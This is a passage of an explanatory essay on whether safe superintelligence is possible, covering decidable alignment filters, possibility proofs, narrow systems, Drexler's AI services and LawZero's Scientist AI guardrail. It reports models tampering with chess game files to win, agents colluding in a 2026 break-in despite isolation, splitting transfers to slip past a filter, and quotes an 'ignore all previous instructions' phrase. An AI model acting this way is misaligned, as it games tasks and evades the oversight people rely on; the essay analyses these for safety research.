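There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of readings, so an inspector can try them all. If she allows one second for each and counts a late response as a failure, the test takes at most about 17 minutes. The two sensors are both on in 256 of the combinations. If the program responds in time on every run and never outputs "open" on those 256, the inspector has proved that it is safe in the required sense.

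As with bridges, we can learn little about the designs people build by counting the possible ones. There are $3^{1024}$ ways to assign one of the three replies to each combination. The share of them that never open the valve when they shouldn't is $(2/3)^{256}$, or about one in $10^{45}$. Almost every possible controller is therefore dangerous, yet any competent programmer could write and check a safe one in an afternoon.

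Exhaustive checking soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer. An input of 300 bits, roughly as much information as 37 characters of plain text, has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues suggest checking regions of inputs instead, since an ordinary neural network divides its inputs into regions and applies the same simple rule throughout each one. This takes less work, though the number of regions can also be enormous.

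### Systems that always stop

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and conclude from it that developers should choose an architecture that guarantees the properties they need, including that the system always stops, rather than train an arbitrary model and then try to establish that it is aligned.

An ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, each of which finishes. If the inputs also have a fixed length, someone could in principle run the network on all of them and check each output with what Melo and colleagues call a *judge function*, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. Under these assumptions, alignment is *decidable*, meaning that some procedure always gives the correct answer eventually, though it may take far too long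 to be useful.

The fixed length of the inputs matters as much as the guarantee that the program stops. Suppose a program accepts any even number greater than 2, however large, and tries every way of writing it as the sum of two prime numbers. If it finds one, it prints "fine", and if it finds none, it opens the gates of the dam. The program stops on every input, but it is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. They have checked the conjecture up to $4 \times 10^{18}$, but that doesn't prove it for larger numbers.

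Melo and colleagues also describe a way to build aligned systems without testing every input. A filter runs the judge function on each output before releasing it, and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless standard reply. If the judge function is correct and the model always stops, everything the combined system releases is guaranteed to be acceptable. The filter adds computing time and somewhat reduces accuracy. One can extend the method by starting with a finite set of components proved to have some property and joining them only in ways that preserve it, which yields infinitely many larger systems with the same property.

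The difficulty has moved to writing the judge function, which Melo and colleagues assume already exists. They say that defining it is the main practical obstacle. The function is easy to write if the requirement is that a number lies between 0 and 1, an example they use. For a plan to reorganise a country's power grid, it would have to predict the plan's effects and determine which of them people would accept.

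Agents raise a further difficulty because they run a model in a loop. Developers can cap the length of each answer, but the loop may still go on forever. The judge may also approve every step without detecting their combined effect. For example, if a filter blocks bank transfers above $100, an agent can still move $1 million by making 10,000 transfers of $100. To make the whole system stop, Melo and colleagues propose a counter that covers the entire run, or a built-in parameter that eventually forces the model into a final state it can't leave. They acknowledge that this limits what a system can do over long periods.

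Melo and colleagues respond to the objection that Rice's theorem never strictly applies to real computers because their memories are finite. They point out that a machine with a million bits of memory has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, too many for anyone to go through. They would like the number of cases to be nearer $2^{80}$, with only about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to study one by one.

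By the paper's own account, a system that always stops may still be misaligned, and the same technique could also produce a system that is provably misaligned. Decidability means only that someone could in principle compute whether a system is aligned.

### Machines that rewrite themselves

Yampolskiy's hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, is harder for this approach because a proof about the first version would have to cover every later version. A natural rule would let the machine adopt a successor only after proving it safe. But the successor will act on whatever it proves. If both use the same logic, the first machine can rely on the successor's proofs only if it can show that its own logic never proves anything false. Löb's theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy include in their survey, implies that a consistent formal system can't in general prove this about itself.

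The obstacle is real, but there are ways around it. The machine could adopt only successors that reason with a weaker logic, which it can prove sound, although each generation could then prove less than its parent. It could let people check the changes. Or its builders could leave out self-modification, which would give a safe system but not the kind Yampolskiy has in mind.

### Arguments that a safe superintelligence must be possible

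Defenders of safe superintelligence have a short argument that it is possible in principle. Imagine the best possible team of human advisers, with up to ten billion members, and suppose that by reading reports and sending instructions the team could steer the world to an acceptable future. The argument has four steps:

1. The team receives a finite amount of information and sends out a finite amount, because a finite region of space can hold only so many bits.
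2. Seen from outside, then, the team behaves like a finite table that pairs every possible history of reports with an instruction.
3. Some computer program reproduces any given finite table.
4. So there is a possible program that sends the same instructions as the team and brings about the same future.

The proof is nonconstructive, since it doesn't show what the table's entries are. Nobody could build the table either, because even 300 bits of reports would require more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. A practical program would have to compute its answers compactly, as brains do. Such a program seems possible, but the four steps don't prove that it is.

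Critics have objected that the argument assumes what it needs to show. If whatever produces the best outcome counts as a superintelligence, then a good superintelligence exists by definition. Calling the best possible government a monarchy wouldn't persuade someone who doubts that monarchy can produce good government. Defenders can give a better reply by defining the level of capability independently of the outcome. A program that matches ten billion well-organised people at every task would greatly exceed any individual, so it passes many reasonable thresholds for superintelligence. But a pessimist can accept this and claim that the danger begins beyond what any human team could do, at a level the proof doesn't cover.

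Another objection is that a table is a mathematical object, while a computer is part of the world it acts on. It uses electricity, gives off heat, takes time to answer and may tempt someone to steal it. The proof covers only the match with the team's messages. The other effects may be small, but a complete proof would have to include them.

A variant of the argument starts from the assumption that for every human there could be a program whose output no detector can distinguish from that person's, even if the detector combines people and machines and uses up to $10^{35}$ computing operations. In the thought experiment, these programs replace the people who run the world one at a time, starting with a president. If some replacement made a detectable difference to what happens, the rest of the world would itself be a detector, which the assumption rules out. After the last replacement, a vast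 organisation of AI systems governs the world as the people it replaced would have done.

Small differences between the imitations and the people they replace can add up. If each replacement changes the probabilities of possible futures by at most $\varepsilon$, then $N$ replacements can change them by up to $N\varepsilon$. For eight billion people, $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$ keeps the total below 1%, but $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$ gives no useful bound. The imitations therefore have to be almost perfect, and passing every test that people could feasibly run is not enough.

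"Safe" here also means only that a machine is no more dangerous than the person it imitates. A faithful imitation of a general who would have staged a coup would stage it too. If its assumption holds, the argument supports the claim that replacing humans with machines need not add danger. That comparison with humans is the relevant one in a dispute about whether the danger is inherent in AI.

A superintelligence could have every ability and choose to use none of them. This is an even simpler counterexample to the claim that every superintelligence is unsafe than one whose overriding goal is to shut down when someone asks. Nobody would want a system that does nothing, and if it disabled itself permanently, it would arguably stop being a superintelligence. But it is still a counterexample if it keeps its abilities and doesn't use them.

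### Whether a safe system would stay safe

All these arguments concern what a system does over a limited period. Some pessimists accept that an AI might be safe when its makers switch it on but argue that it would eventually become dangerous. They imagine an AI that maintains itself for centuries, replacing worn-out hardware and revising its software. Its parts will vary, and variants that happen to help the system persist and spread will become more common, as in natural selection, even if nobody intends this. Machines also need different conditions from people. For example, they do well in cold, dry places without oxygen, which corrodes metal. Over a long enough time, the argument goes, the system would reshape its surroundings to suit machines, and no control mechanism could detect and correct every harmful change. Those who find this convincing compare the search for permanent control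 to the search for perpetual motion.

Defenders reply that a single aligned superintelligence would foresee this and could keep its design fixed, or shut itself down before the changes became uncontrollable. Natural selection needs heritable variation, which digital copying can nearly eliminate. A well-designed 256-bit checksum misses only about one in $2^{256}$ random copying errors. Pessimists can answer that hardware still wears unevenly, that a system which keeps learning changes by design, and that no machine can fully predict both itself and its surroundings. But control doesn't require full prediction, just as a thermostat can keep a room warm without a weather forecast.

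Whether a system can stay safe indefinitely depends largely on whether its yearly risk stays above some fixed level. If the chance of irreversible drift is always at least $p$ a year, the chance of avoiding it for $t$ years is at most $(1-p)^t$, which falls towards zero. At 0.1% a year, only 37% of systems would still be safe after a thousand years. If instead the chance starts at 1% and halves every year as the system gets better at correcting itself, the yearly risks add up to 2%, and the chance of staying safe forever is at least 98%. The drift argument shows that lasting safety requires constant correction, but to show that lasting safety is impossible, it would also need a reason why the yearly risk can't keep falling. General remarks about the limits of prediction don't provide one.

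Even if the argument worked, it would apply only to systems that run and maintain themselves indefinitely. A system that stops after each job, as Melo and colleagues recommend, wouldn't have centuries to drift.

### What a proof of possibility is worth

The arguments for possibility make the claim that every AI is unsafe very hard to defend, at least for AIs no more capable than the best human teams. They partly meet Yampolskiy's demand for a reason to think the problem is solvable. They don't show how hard it would be to find or train a safe system, or how to recognise one.

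A nonconstructive proof can still be useful to engineers. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that, with a suitable code, messages can travel over a noisy line with almost no errors at any transmission rate below a certain limit. He did it by averaging over randomly chosen codes, without constructing a practical one. The theorem gave engineers a target, but they took until 1993 to come close to it with codes that could be decoded efficiently.

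Shannon's proof, however, showed that good codes are plentiful, so engineers knew that the difficulty was in decoding them. The proofs about superintelligence show only that at least one safe program is possible. They don't show that safe programs are common among those that training could produce, or that a developer who had one could tell it apart from a program that behaves well only while someone is watching.

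## Narrow systems as examples of safe AI

Some AI systems that far surpass humans at a difficult task have run for years without anyone losing control of them. The best known are programs that play chess and Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Unlike the proofs of possibility, these systems have been built, so engineers can examine how they work, as can anyone who doubts that they are safe.

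### What the game players and AlphaFold compute

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It used two neural networks. One estimated how likely each legal move was to be worth playing, and the other estimated who would win. A search procedure used both to explore possible continuations. AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

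AlphaZero's search repeatedly picks a move to examine further. In position $s$, it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ measures how well the move has turned out in the search so far, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gave it before any search. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, $N(s)$ is the total for all moves, and $c$ sets how much the program explores. Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has tried one move 15 times and another once. If the first has $Q = 0.5$ and $P = 0.6$, it scores 0.65. If the second has $Q = 0.4$ and $P = 0.3$, it scores 1.0, so the search tries it next even though its results so far are worse. After many rounds, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

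Like other chess programs, AlphaZero is agentic in the strict sense. It even shows a kind of instrumental convergence, because it protects its king and gains space in almost every game, whatever the opening. But it can only gain advantages within the game. Its search includes no position in which someone switches off the computer, and no legal move would prevent a shutdown. A stronger version would play better chess but would still choose from the same moves.

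Unlike AlphaZero, Omohundro's imaginary chess robot, which might rob people to pay for tutoring, knows about money and can act outside the game. Something like that robot now exists in a mild form. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told general-purpose language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some of the models tried to tamper with the game's files instead of playing on. The engine was far better at chess than the models but had no way to do this.

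AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and doesn't choose actions. The second version, which DeepMind presented in 2020, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and related sequences from other organisms. It outputs a position for each atom and an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is. No human can work out most of these shapes from the sequence, and measuring one in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind trained the system mainly by comparing its predictions with structures that laboratories had already measured. That comparison doesn't reward a prediction for what biologists later do with it.

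The examples of AlphaZero and AlphaFold are not mathematical proofs of safety, and the software around such programs can have faults. But nobody has described a plausible way for either program to escape human control, so skill far above human level in one domain does not by itself produce that risk. If "above level $c$" meant superhuman skill at some difficult task, existing systems would already have refuted the every-AI claim.

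DeepMind trained AlphaZero by reinforcement learning, which Bengio blames for goal-seeking in current models, so that method alone isn't enough to make a system dangerous. But unlike a modern AI agent, AlphaZero never learned from human writing, had a reward for winning that matched exactly what its developers wanted, and couldn't act outside the game. Its example doesn't show which of these differences keeps it safe.

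### Safe from what?

A narrow system can be harmless in one respect and not in another. KataGo, a free Go program similar to AlphaZero, is far stronger than any human in normal play. But in 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a program of this kind, using a trick that researchers had found with software. If KataGo had been controlling something important, this weakness would have mattered a great deal. It makes KataGo unreliable, but it gives no reason to fear that KataGo will resist being switched off.

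Misuse is a more serious problem for narrow systems. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an exercise at a company that used AI to look for new medicines and normally tried to avoid toxic molecules. After a conference on chemical and biological threats asked the company how its technology might be abused, its researchers had the software look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it listed about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, and predictions of toxicity can be wrong. They wrote that they had worked in the field for decades without seriously considering such misuse.

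The software stayed under its users' control and did what they asked, both before and during the exercise. Improving human control over such a system would not reduce this risk and might increase it, since a malicious user also wants software that follows instructions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a similar concern about biological design tools, AI systems that help scientists design proteins and other biological molecules. The abilities that make these tools useful for medicine could also help someone cause harm. The report cites research that found safeguards in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. Roughly a quarter of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source, so their makers can't easily withdraw them or restrict who uses them. The report qualifies how much danger this adds in practice, because turning a design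 into a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill.

So a counterexample refutes a claim of inherent risk only for the risk that it lacks. Let $R_1(x)$ mean that $x$ carries a risk of loss of control and $R_2(x)$ that it is open to serious misuse. A drug-discovery model may show that some capable AI lacks the first risk, which leaves the second untouched. Nor can one safely combine different examples:

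$$\exists x\,(A(x) \wedge \neg R_1(x)) \;\wedge\; \exists y\,(A(y) \wedge \neg R_2(y)) \;\not\Rightarrow\; \exists z\,(A(z) \wedge \neg R_1(z) \wedge \neg R_2(z)).$$

If one AI system avoids one risk and another system avoids a second, there may still be no system that avoids both. AlphaZero poses neither risk to any serious degree, but only because chess moves have almost no use outside chess. A tool that is good at designing molecules, by contrast, is useful to anyone who wants molecules, including harmful ones.

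### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Superhuman chess seems much safer than superhuman competence in general. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) offers a possible explanation. It argues that the danger is greatest in systems that combine autonomy (independence of action), generality (a broad and adaptable range of tasks) and intelligence (competence at those tasks).

Autonomy in this sense is different from agency. AlphaGo chooses its own moves but acts only within a game that people have set up, so Aguirre can class it as controllable. His examples cover most of the possible combinations:

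| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that bids in auctions | yes | no | no |
| Small language model | no | yes | no |
| AlphaGo | no | no | yes |
| Self-driving car | yes | no | yes |
| Limited personal assistant | yes | yes | no |
| Passive question-answerer | no | yes | yes |
| Full artificial general intelligence | yes | yes | yes |

Part of the reasoning is that developers can predict what kind of thing a narrow system will do. They know a top chess program will play chess, even though nobody can predict its moves, since anyone who could would be able to beat it. Aguirre says that even the range of things a general system will do is unpredictable. Developers trained GPT-4 to generate text, and it acquired abilities they had not planned or expected. Autonomy makes this worse, because a system that acts with little supervision can do something unexpected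 before anyone has reviewed the action.

*Keep the Future Human* doesn't claim that systems outside the danger region are safe. Its chapter on what to build instead, *Engineering the future*, says that systems with two of the properties need "major efforts to manage". It adds that being a tool means only that a system isn't *inherently* unsafe, and compares a chainsaw, which can take off a leg but has no purposes of its own, with a pet tiger. The risks it lists for AI tools include help with chemical weapons, which today require money and a team of willing chemists, as well as impersonation, job losses and manipulation. Its answer to whether people can manage all this is "a clear…maybe", and it is hopeful only as long as the tools stay comparable to the best systems of March 2025, when it was written. The models that broke into Hugging Face sixteen months later were more autonomous and much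 more capable.

The account is plausible, but safe narrow systems are weak evidence for it because they fit equally well with the simpler view that generality alone is the problem. Systems with two of the properties would help distinguish these views, especially a very capable, general system with little autonomy. Aguirre considers such a passive "oracle" useful and permissible, but critics doubt that it would stay passive once people connected it to tools.

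He calls the superhuman general AI that companies are pursuing "inherently uncontrollable", but in a note he holds out hope that a very carefully constructed general intelligence, built by totally different methods, might have provable safety properties. His claim is therefore about a type of system and the way it is made, and it allows for a safe general system as well as safe narrow ones.

### The objection that narrow systems were never in question

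People who believe advanced AI is inherently dangerous can reply that chess programs are irrelevant. Yampolskiy had already excluded tic-tac-toe programs, and a harder game doesn't obviously change the argument. The superintelligence that worries Yudkowsky and Bostrom is a system that can make plans about the whole world.

This objection succeeds against anyone who cites AlphaZero to show that a general superintelligence would be safe. But narrow systems are still relevant, because some people speak as if more intelligence always meant more danger, and AlphaZero is a clear exception. Also, if a large collection of narrow systems could give people everything they want, they might never need the kind of AI that the pessimists fear, even if the pessimists are right about it.

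### Many services instead of one general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that narrow systems could together perform any task a general agent could. In his model, "comprehensive AI services", each system performs a bounded task, and some systems have the task of building new services for jobs that no existing service covers. The range of services can therefore expand, and AI research itself can speed up, without any single system that improves itself.

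Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces another and stops. To translate very well, it may need a great deal of knowledge about history, psychology and engineering, perhaps more than any human has. But it needs that knowledge only to translate, and doesn't need plans for the future of the world. So in Drexler's view, a system with a narrow task can have broad knowledge, which makes the services he describes much more powerful than a collection of chess programs.

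He also disputes the common assumption that stronger optimisation makes a system more dangerous. If developers optimise for a bounded task and penalise the use of computing power, they tend to remove abilities that don't help with the task. Just as a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, he writes, an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path".

This prediction has held up poorly. Developers have since found it cheaper to train one large general model and adapt it to many jobs, so the same chatbot can translate a letter and plan a driving route. Drexler could still answer that each use of the model is a bounded task, and that being able to plan a route doesn't give a system any reason to travel. He also suggested in 2019 that if general learning produced troublesome agents, developers could use them to build compact systems without the dangerous goals. But developers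 would then have to impose specialisation, which he had expected to result from the pressure for efficiency.

### Whether the services would add up to an agent

Drexler denies that a collection of bounded services must behave like the single agent he hopes to avoid, though it might. There is no standard way to combine different agents' goals into one, and the agents may work against each other. For instance, some services propose plans while others look for faults in them. A user can also consult one service and then its competitor, which would make no sense if the two were a single agent.

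*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* turns this into advice about preventing collusion. Systems can collude more easily when they are few and similar, communicate freely, and meet repeatedly. Collusion is harder when a single defector can ruin the scheme, and when the systems have different histories, opposing tasks, and few ways to communicate. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 50% chance of exposing a deceptive plan. If their chances are independent, all ten miss it about once in a thousand times. If they are copies of one model and overlook the same things, they all miss it about half the time, the same as a single reviewer would.

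The break-in of July 2026 is a rough test of Drexler's argument. The agents had similar training and a shared message board, both of which he says favour collusion. The attack did not depend on all of them taking part, since hundreds stayed out. Drexler could fairly say that this was nothing like the architecture he recommends, but OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, and the isolation failed. Limits on communication are harder to maintain than to design when the components are good at finding gaps.

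Separate AI services can also come to act like a single agent without colluding. A company might use different services to forecast demand, set prices, order stock and check legality, and regularly replace whichever one seems to be holding back profits. It will replace a checker that often halts sales with one that halts them less often, and may later replace that one with an even more lenient one. No service has the goal of escaping oversight, yet the system as a whole pursues profit and gradually weakens the check on it.

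Drexler accepts that this could happen. He writes that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", warns that coupled services may develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and asks for more research on how to avoid it. He also admits that people could deliberately use AI services to build a dangerous general agent, and he considers open-ended money-making machines especially difficult to deal with. He thinks people would have little reason to build general agents, since services could do the same work. Critics reply that someone who wants only to get richer may well prefer an agent that looks for opportunities without being asked.

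Drexler also presents human organisations as evidence that people can coordinate superhuman abilities without creating a single superhuman mind. But organisations often try to survive and gain resources, and he says they may be drawn towards such goals. This doesn't show that AI services would take over, since most companies don't, but it does mean that the safety of each part is not enough to establish the safety of the whole. Many of the parts he describes already exist, but the complete system, with checks that work at a superhuman level, is still a proposed design.

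### Microsoft's domain-specific superintelligence

Microsoft has adopted part of this outlook. In November 2025 it announced a team to pursue what its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, calls "humanist superintelligence". He promised safer and more human-centred models (Axios, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman says that nobody has given him a reassuring answer about how to contain a system that keeps getting smarter than people. He would therefore favour systems that focus on particular problems and have limited autonomy, which he expects to be easier to contain and align.

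Suleyman's chief example is a diagnostic program, MAI-DxO, which solved 85% of a set of difficult published medical cases, compared with about 20% for human doctors. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because the doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books. MAI-DxO is less narrow than AlphaFold. It coordinates general-purpose language models, and got its best result with one from OpenAI, so only the coordination is specialised. Suleyman also plans an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, organise their lives and get things done, a range of tasks that is hard to describe as a single domain.

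When Microsoft made the announcement, it had a research result and a position, but no superintelligence of this kind in use. Suleyman described the diagnostic work as not yet in production, and OECD's *Microsoft Launches Superintelligent Medical AI Initiative* (2025) listed the planned system as not yet operational. According to *Microsoft's Superintelligence Team to Target Medical Diagnosis*, Suleyman expected medical superintelligence to be within reach in two to three years, though it would still need breakthroughs.

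The same report quotes him as wanting specialist models that pose "virtually no existential risk whatsoever". That is a reasonable expectation for a system like AlphaFold with respect to loss of control. But one of his examples was AI that develops new molecules, and Urbina's company already had such software when the conference asked how someone might abuse it.

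## A proposed non-agentic design: how Scientist AI is meant to be safe

AlphaFold makes predictions about proteins and pursues no goals. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would also make predictions without pursuing goals, but on any question people can put into words. In Aguirre's table, it would be a passive question-answerer, which is general and highly capable but not autonomous.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One component would generate theories to explain data and another would use the theories to answer questions, both with an explicit measure of uncertainty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, written by a team led by Bengio and released by LawZero in July 2026, gives a more detailed version and a mathematical argument for its safety. An overview in LawZero's *Research* divides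 agency into affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero wants to restrict the first two while increasing intelligence.

### Turning text into evidence

Bengio blames some of the unwanted goals of current AI systems on pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate human writing. His team wants to build a system that learns from human text without imitating it.

Their method, *contextualization*, sorts all training text into two kinds of record. A *factual observation* states a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven result. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" can be true. When the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward,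 the dataset records only that the website published this, and the system has to estimate whether the claim is true.

Claims then serve as evidence. Suppose a compound has a 10% chance of being toxic before anyone writes about it, and a journal then claims that it is. If the journal would make that claim about 80% of toxic compounds and 5% of harmless ones, the probability of toxicity rises to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64.$$

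If a second, independent journal with the same track record made the same claim, the probability would rise to 97%. If a website copied the claim from the first journal, the probability would stay at 64%. This is why each record includes its source and date.

"The compound is toxic" is a *latent variable*, something nobody has observed directly but that helps explain the data. When a source makes a claim, training must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for why the source made it. This gives the system practice at estimating what is true, even in subjects like politics, where most of the data are things people said. Bengio's team assumes that facts will usually be the better explanations, since one fact can explain what many people wrote in different languages. They present this assumption for others to test, for example by checking whether rephrasing a question changes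 the system's answer.

The dataset would treat moral claims the same way, recording that people have said "torture is wrong". The team doesn't promise that the system would discover the moral truth. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says the system could predict whether an action violates a moral principle, but wouldn't care about the principle itself.

So far, contextualization has a list of requirements but no algorithm. A person or a program would have to decide what counts as a verified measurement across an enormous amount of text. The obvious tool is an existing language model, but its errors could then enter the data as facts. Bengio's team proposes treating doubtful cases as communication acts, and acknowledges that an attacker might target the sorting process.

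### What the Predictor learns

The central component, called the Predictor and written $Q$, takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns the probability that $y$ is true given $x$. In LawZero's example, the Predictor gives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" a probability of 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but of which words come next.

Training pushes the Predictor towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that results from starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world and updating on the data:

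$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

Here $P_0$ is the *prior*, the probabilities before any data, which could, for example, favour shorter explanations. $D_n$ is the fixed dataset of $n$ records. The 64% for the toxic compound is a small-scale example of a posterior. Nobody can compute $P_n$ for the whole world, because that would mean weighing every possible explanation. The Predictor would therefore be a neural network that approximates $P_n$. Bengio's team requires a training score, the *loss*, that is zero only if the network matches $P_n$ on every question and that rises as the network's answers move further from $P_n$.

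Such a Predictor can be wrong, but they call it honest because its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the network, not on the effects those answers will have. For a hard question, a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system combines the results. People can read the statements to see what an answer was based on.

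The safety argument covers a Predictor trained only on contextualized data, so it does not apply to one that starts out as an ordinary language model. The team suggests that adapting an existing model could still provide useful evidence about the method.

### Deciding which answers to release

The scaffold around the Predictor uses a check called the *guardrail* to decide whether to release each answer. The Predictor estimates the probability of a harm that the designers have specified, first if the system releases the answer and then if it doesn't.

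LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether doing X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. It then estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to one of the specified harms. That is much too high, so the scaffold withholds the 55% and returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

The formal rule uses *log-odds*. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is their natural logarithm. If $H$ is the harmful event, the scaffold withholds an answer when

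$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}) \geq \alpha.$$

LawZero's example doesn't give the probability of harm if the system stays silent. If it were 1%, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, from 1:99 to 3:7, and raise the log-odds by about 3.7. A threshold of $\alpha = 0.69$ would block any answer that doubled the odds, including one that raised a risk from one in a million to two in a million. But it would release an answer that raised a risk from 50% to 60%, because that multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Designers might therefore also want a limit on the absolute risk.

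The guardrail deliberately takes consequences into account. Bengio's team considers this compatible with the Predictor's lack of goals, because the rule for withholding answers is in program code that people can inspect, and the Predictor only supplies the estimates.

LawZero also expects some familiar tricks to work less well on Scientist AI. If a user types "ignore all previous instructions", an ordinary model may obey, whereas Scientist AI would treat the words as a record of what someone wrote. LawZero says this needs more study.

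### Consequence-invariance

A system can make accurate predictions and still have an incentive to steer the world. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. He has this incentive because he can influence the result and gains from being right.

Consequence-invariance removes the gain by requiring that training never reward a Predictor, or select it over another, based on the effects its answers have once people use them. Suppose the footballer were rewarded only for explaining matches that were already over. He could still forecast what would happen if he played badly, but losing the next match on purpose wouldn't improve his score.

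The rule also covers choosing which version of a network to keep. Companies commonly test several versions of a model on users and keep the one that does best. If LawZero kept the Predictor whose forecasts came true most often after release, it would favour versions that made their own forecasts come true. Records of what happened after release may go into a larger dataset for a later training run, but they can't be used to decide whether to keep the version that caused those events.

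*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also gives a mathematical version. If possible futures are swapped in a way that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, consequence-invariant training treats a predictor and its swapped counterpart the same way, so it doesn't favour either future.

In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. If the published forecast gives "up" a chance between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance. A predictor could therefore always be accurate and still push the number towards 10, by making "up" more likely below 10 and "down" more likely above it. A predictor that satisfied the symmetry exactly couldn't do this. If it made "up" more likely at 5, it would have to make "down" more likely by the same amount at −5, but pushing the number towards 10 requires making "up" more likely at both.

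It could, however, steer the number towards 0, because a pull towards 0 stays the same when positive and negative are swapped. Bengio's team points out this gap and adds that in other cases the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which they haven't analysed. They require the symmetry only of the training process, since a partly trained network will make asymmetric errors even if that process is symmetric. They concede that this requirement is hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

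### The safety bound

Training that never rewards steering could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. With enough training, the Predictor should approach the posterior, so a guardrail that would be safe using the posterior's estimates should eventually be safe using the Predictor's. The main theorem covers the period before that, when the Predictor is still some way from the posterior.

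The designers first choose a harmful event $H$, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set limit, compared with releasing no answers at all. Bengio's team sorts all possible predictors into *loss bands*, groups with about the same training score. They prove that at every step of training

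$$P(\text{training has produced a dangerous predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the networks are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. For example, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a thousand.

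The proof takes a few lines because the overall probability is a weighted average of the shares in the bands. Showing that the two quantities are small is harder, and Bengio's team says nobody can compute either one directly in practice.

They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Suppose a mental-health chatbot could severely harm 100 users only by getting 100 risky messages past the guardrail for each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 errors would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

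The team calls this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Errors can share a cause, as they do when reviewers are copies of one model. If 1% of predictors failed to recognise slow manipulation and so made all 10,000 errors, the share would be at least 1%.

### A worked example

An appendix to the paper treats a simplified case in which one can calculate the share. Picture a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with $d_B$ dimensions, one for each independent way of being wrong. Predictors in the same band have arrows of equal length, and the simplification is that the arrows point in all directions equally often. Only $m_H$ of the dimensions matter for the harm. On average, these contain a share $m_H/d_B$ of the total error (measured by squared length), and a predictor is dangerous if they contain at least a share $v_{\text{bad}}$. The share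 of dangerous predictors is then at most

$$\exp\!\left[-\frac{d_B}{2}\,D\right], \qquad D = v_{\text{bad}}\ln\frac{v_{\text{bad}}}{m_H/d_B} + (1-v_{\text{bad}})\ln\frac{1-v_{\text{bad}}}{1-m_H/d_B}.$$

If $d_B = 10{,}000$, $m_H = 100$ and $v_{\text{bad}} = 0.05$, a dangerous predictor has at least 5% of its error in dimensions that contain 1% of the error on average. $D$ is then about 0.0413 and the exponent is about −206, so the share is at most about $2 \times 10^{-90}$. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

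The calculation assumes that only one pattern of errors leads to the harm, and that random networks are no more likely to be dangerous than the even spread of arrows implies. It also leaves out training, which might multiply the share by a factor $e^K$. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Upper limit on the share of dangerous predictors |
|---|---|
| As above, before training | $2 \times 10^{-90}$ |
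| Danger requires 2% of the error instead of 5% | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Original case, with $K = 100$ | $6 \times 10^{-47}$ |
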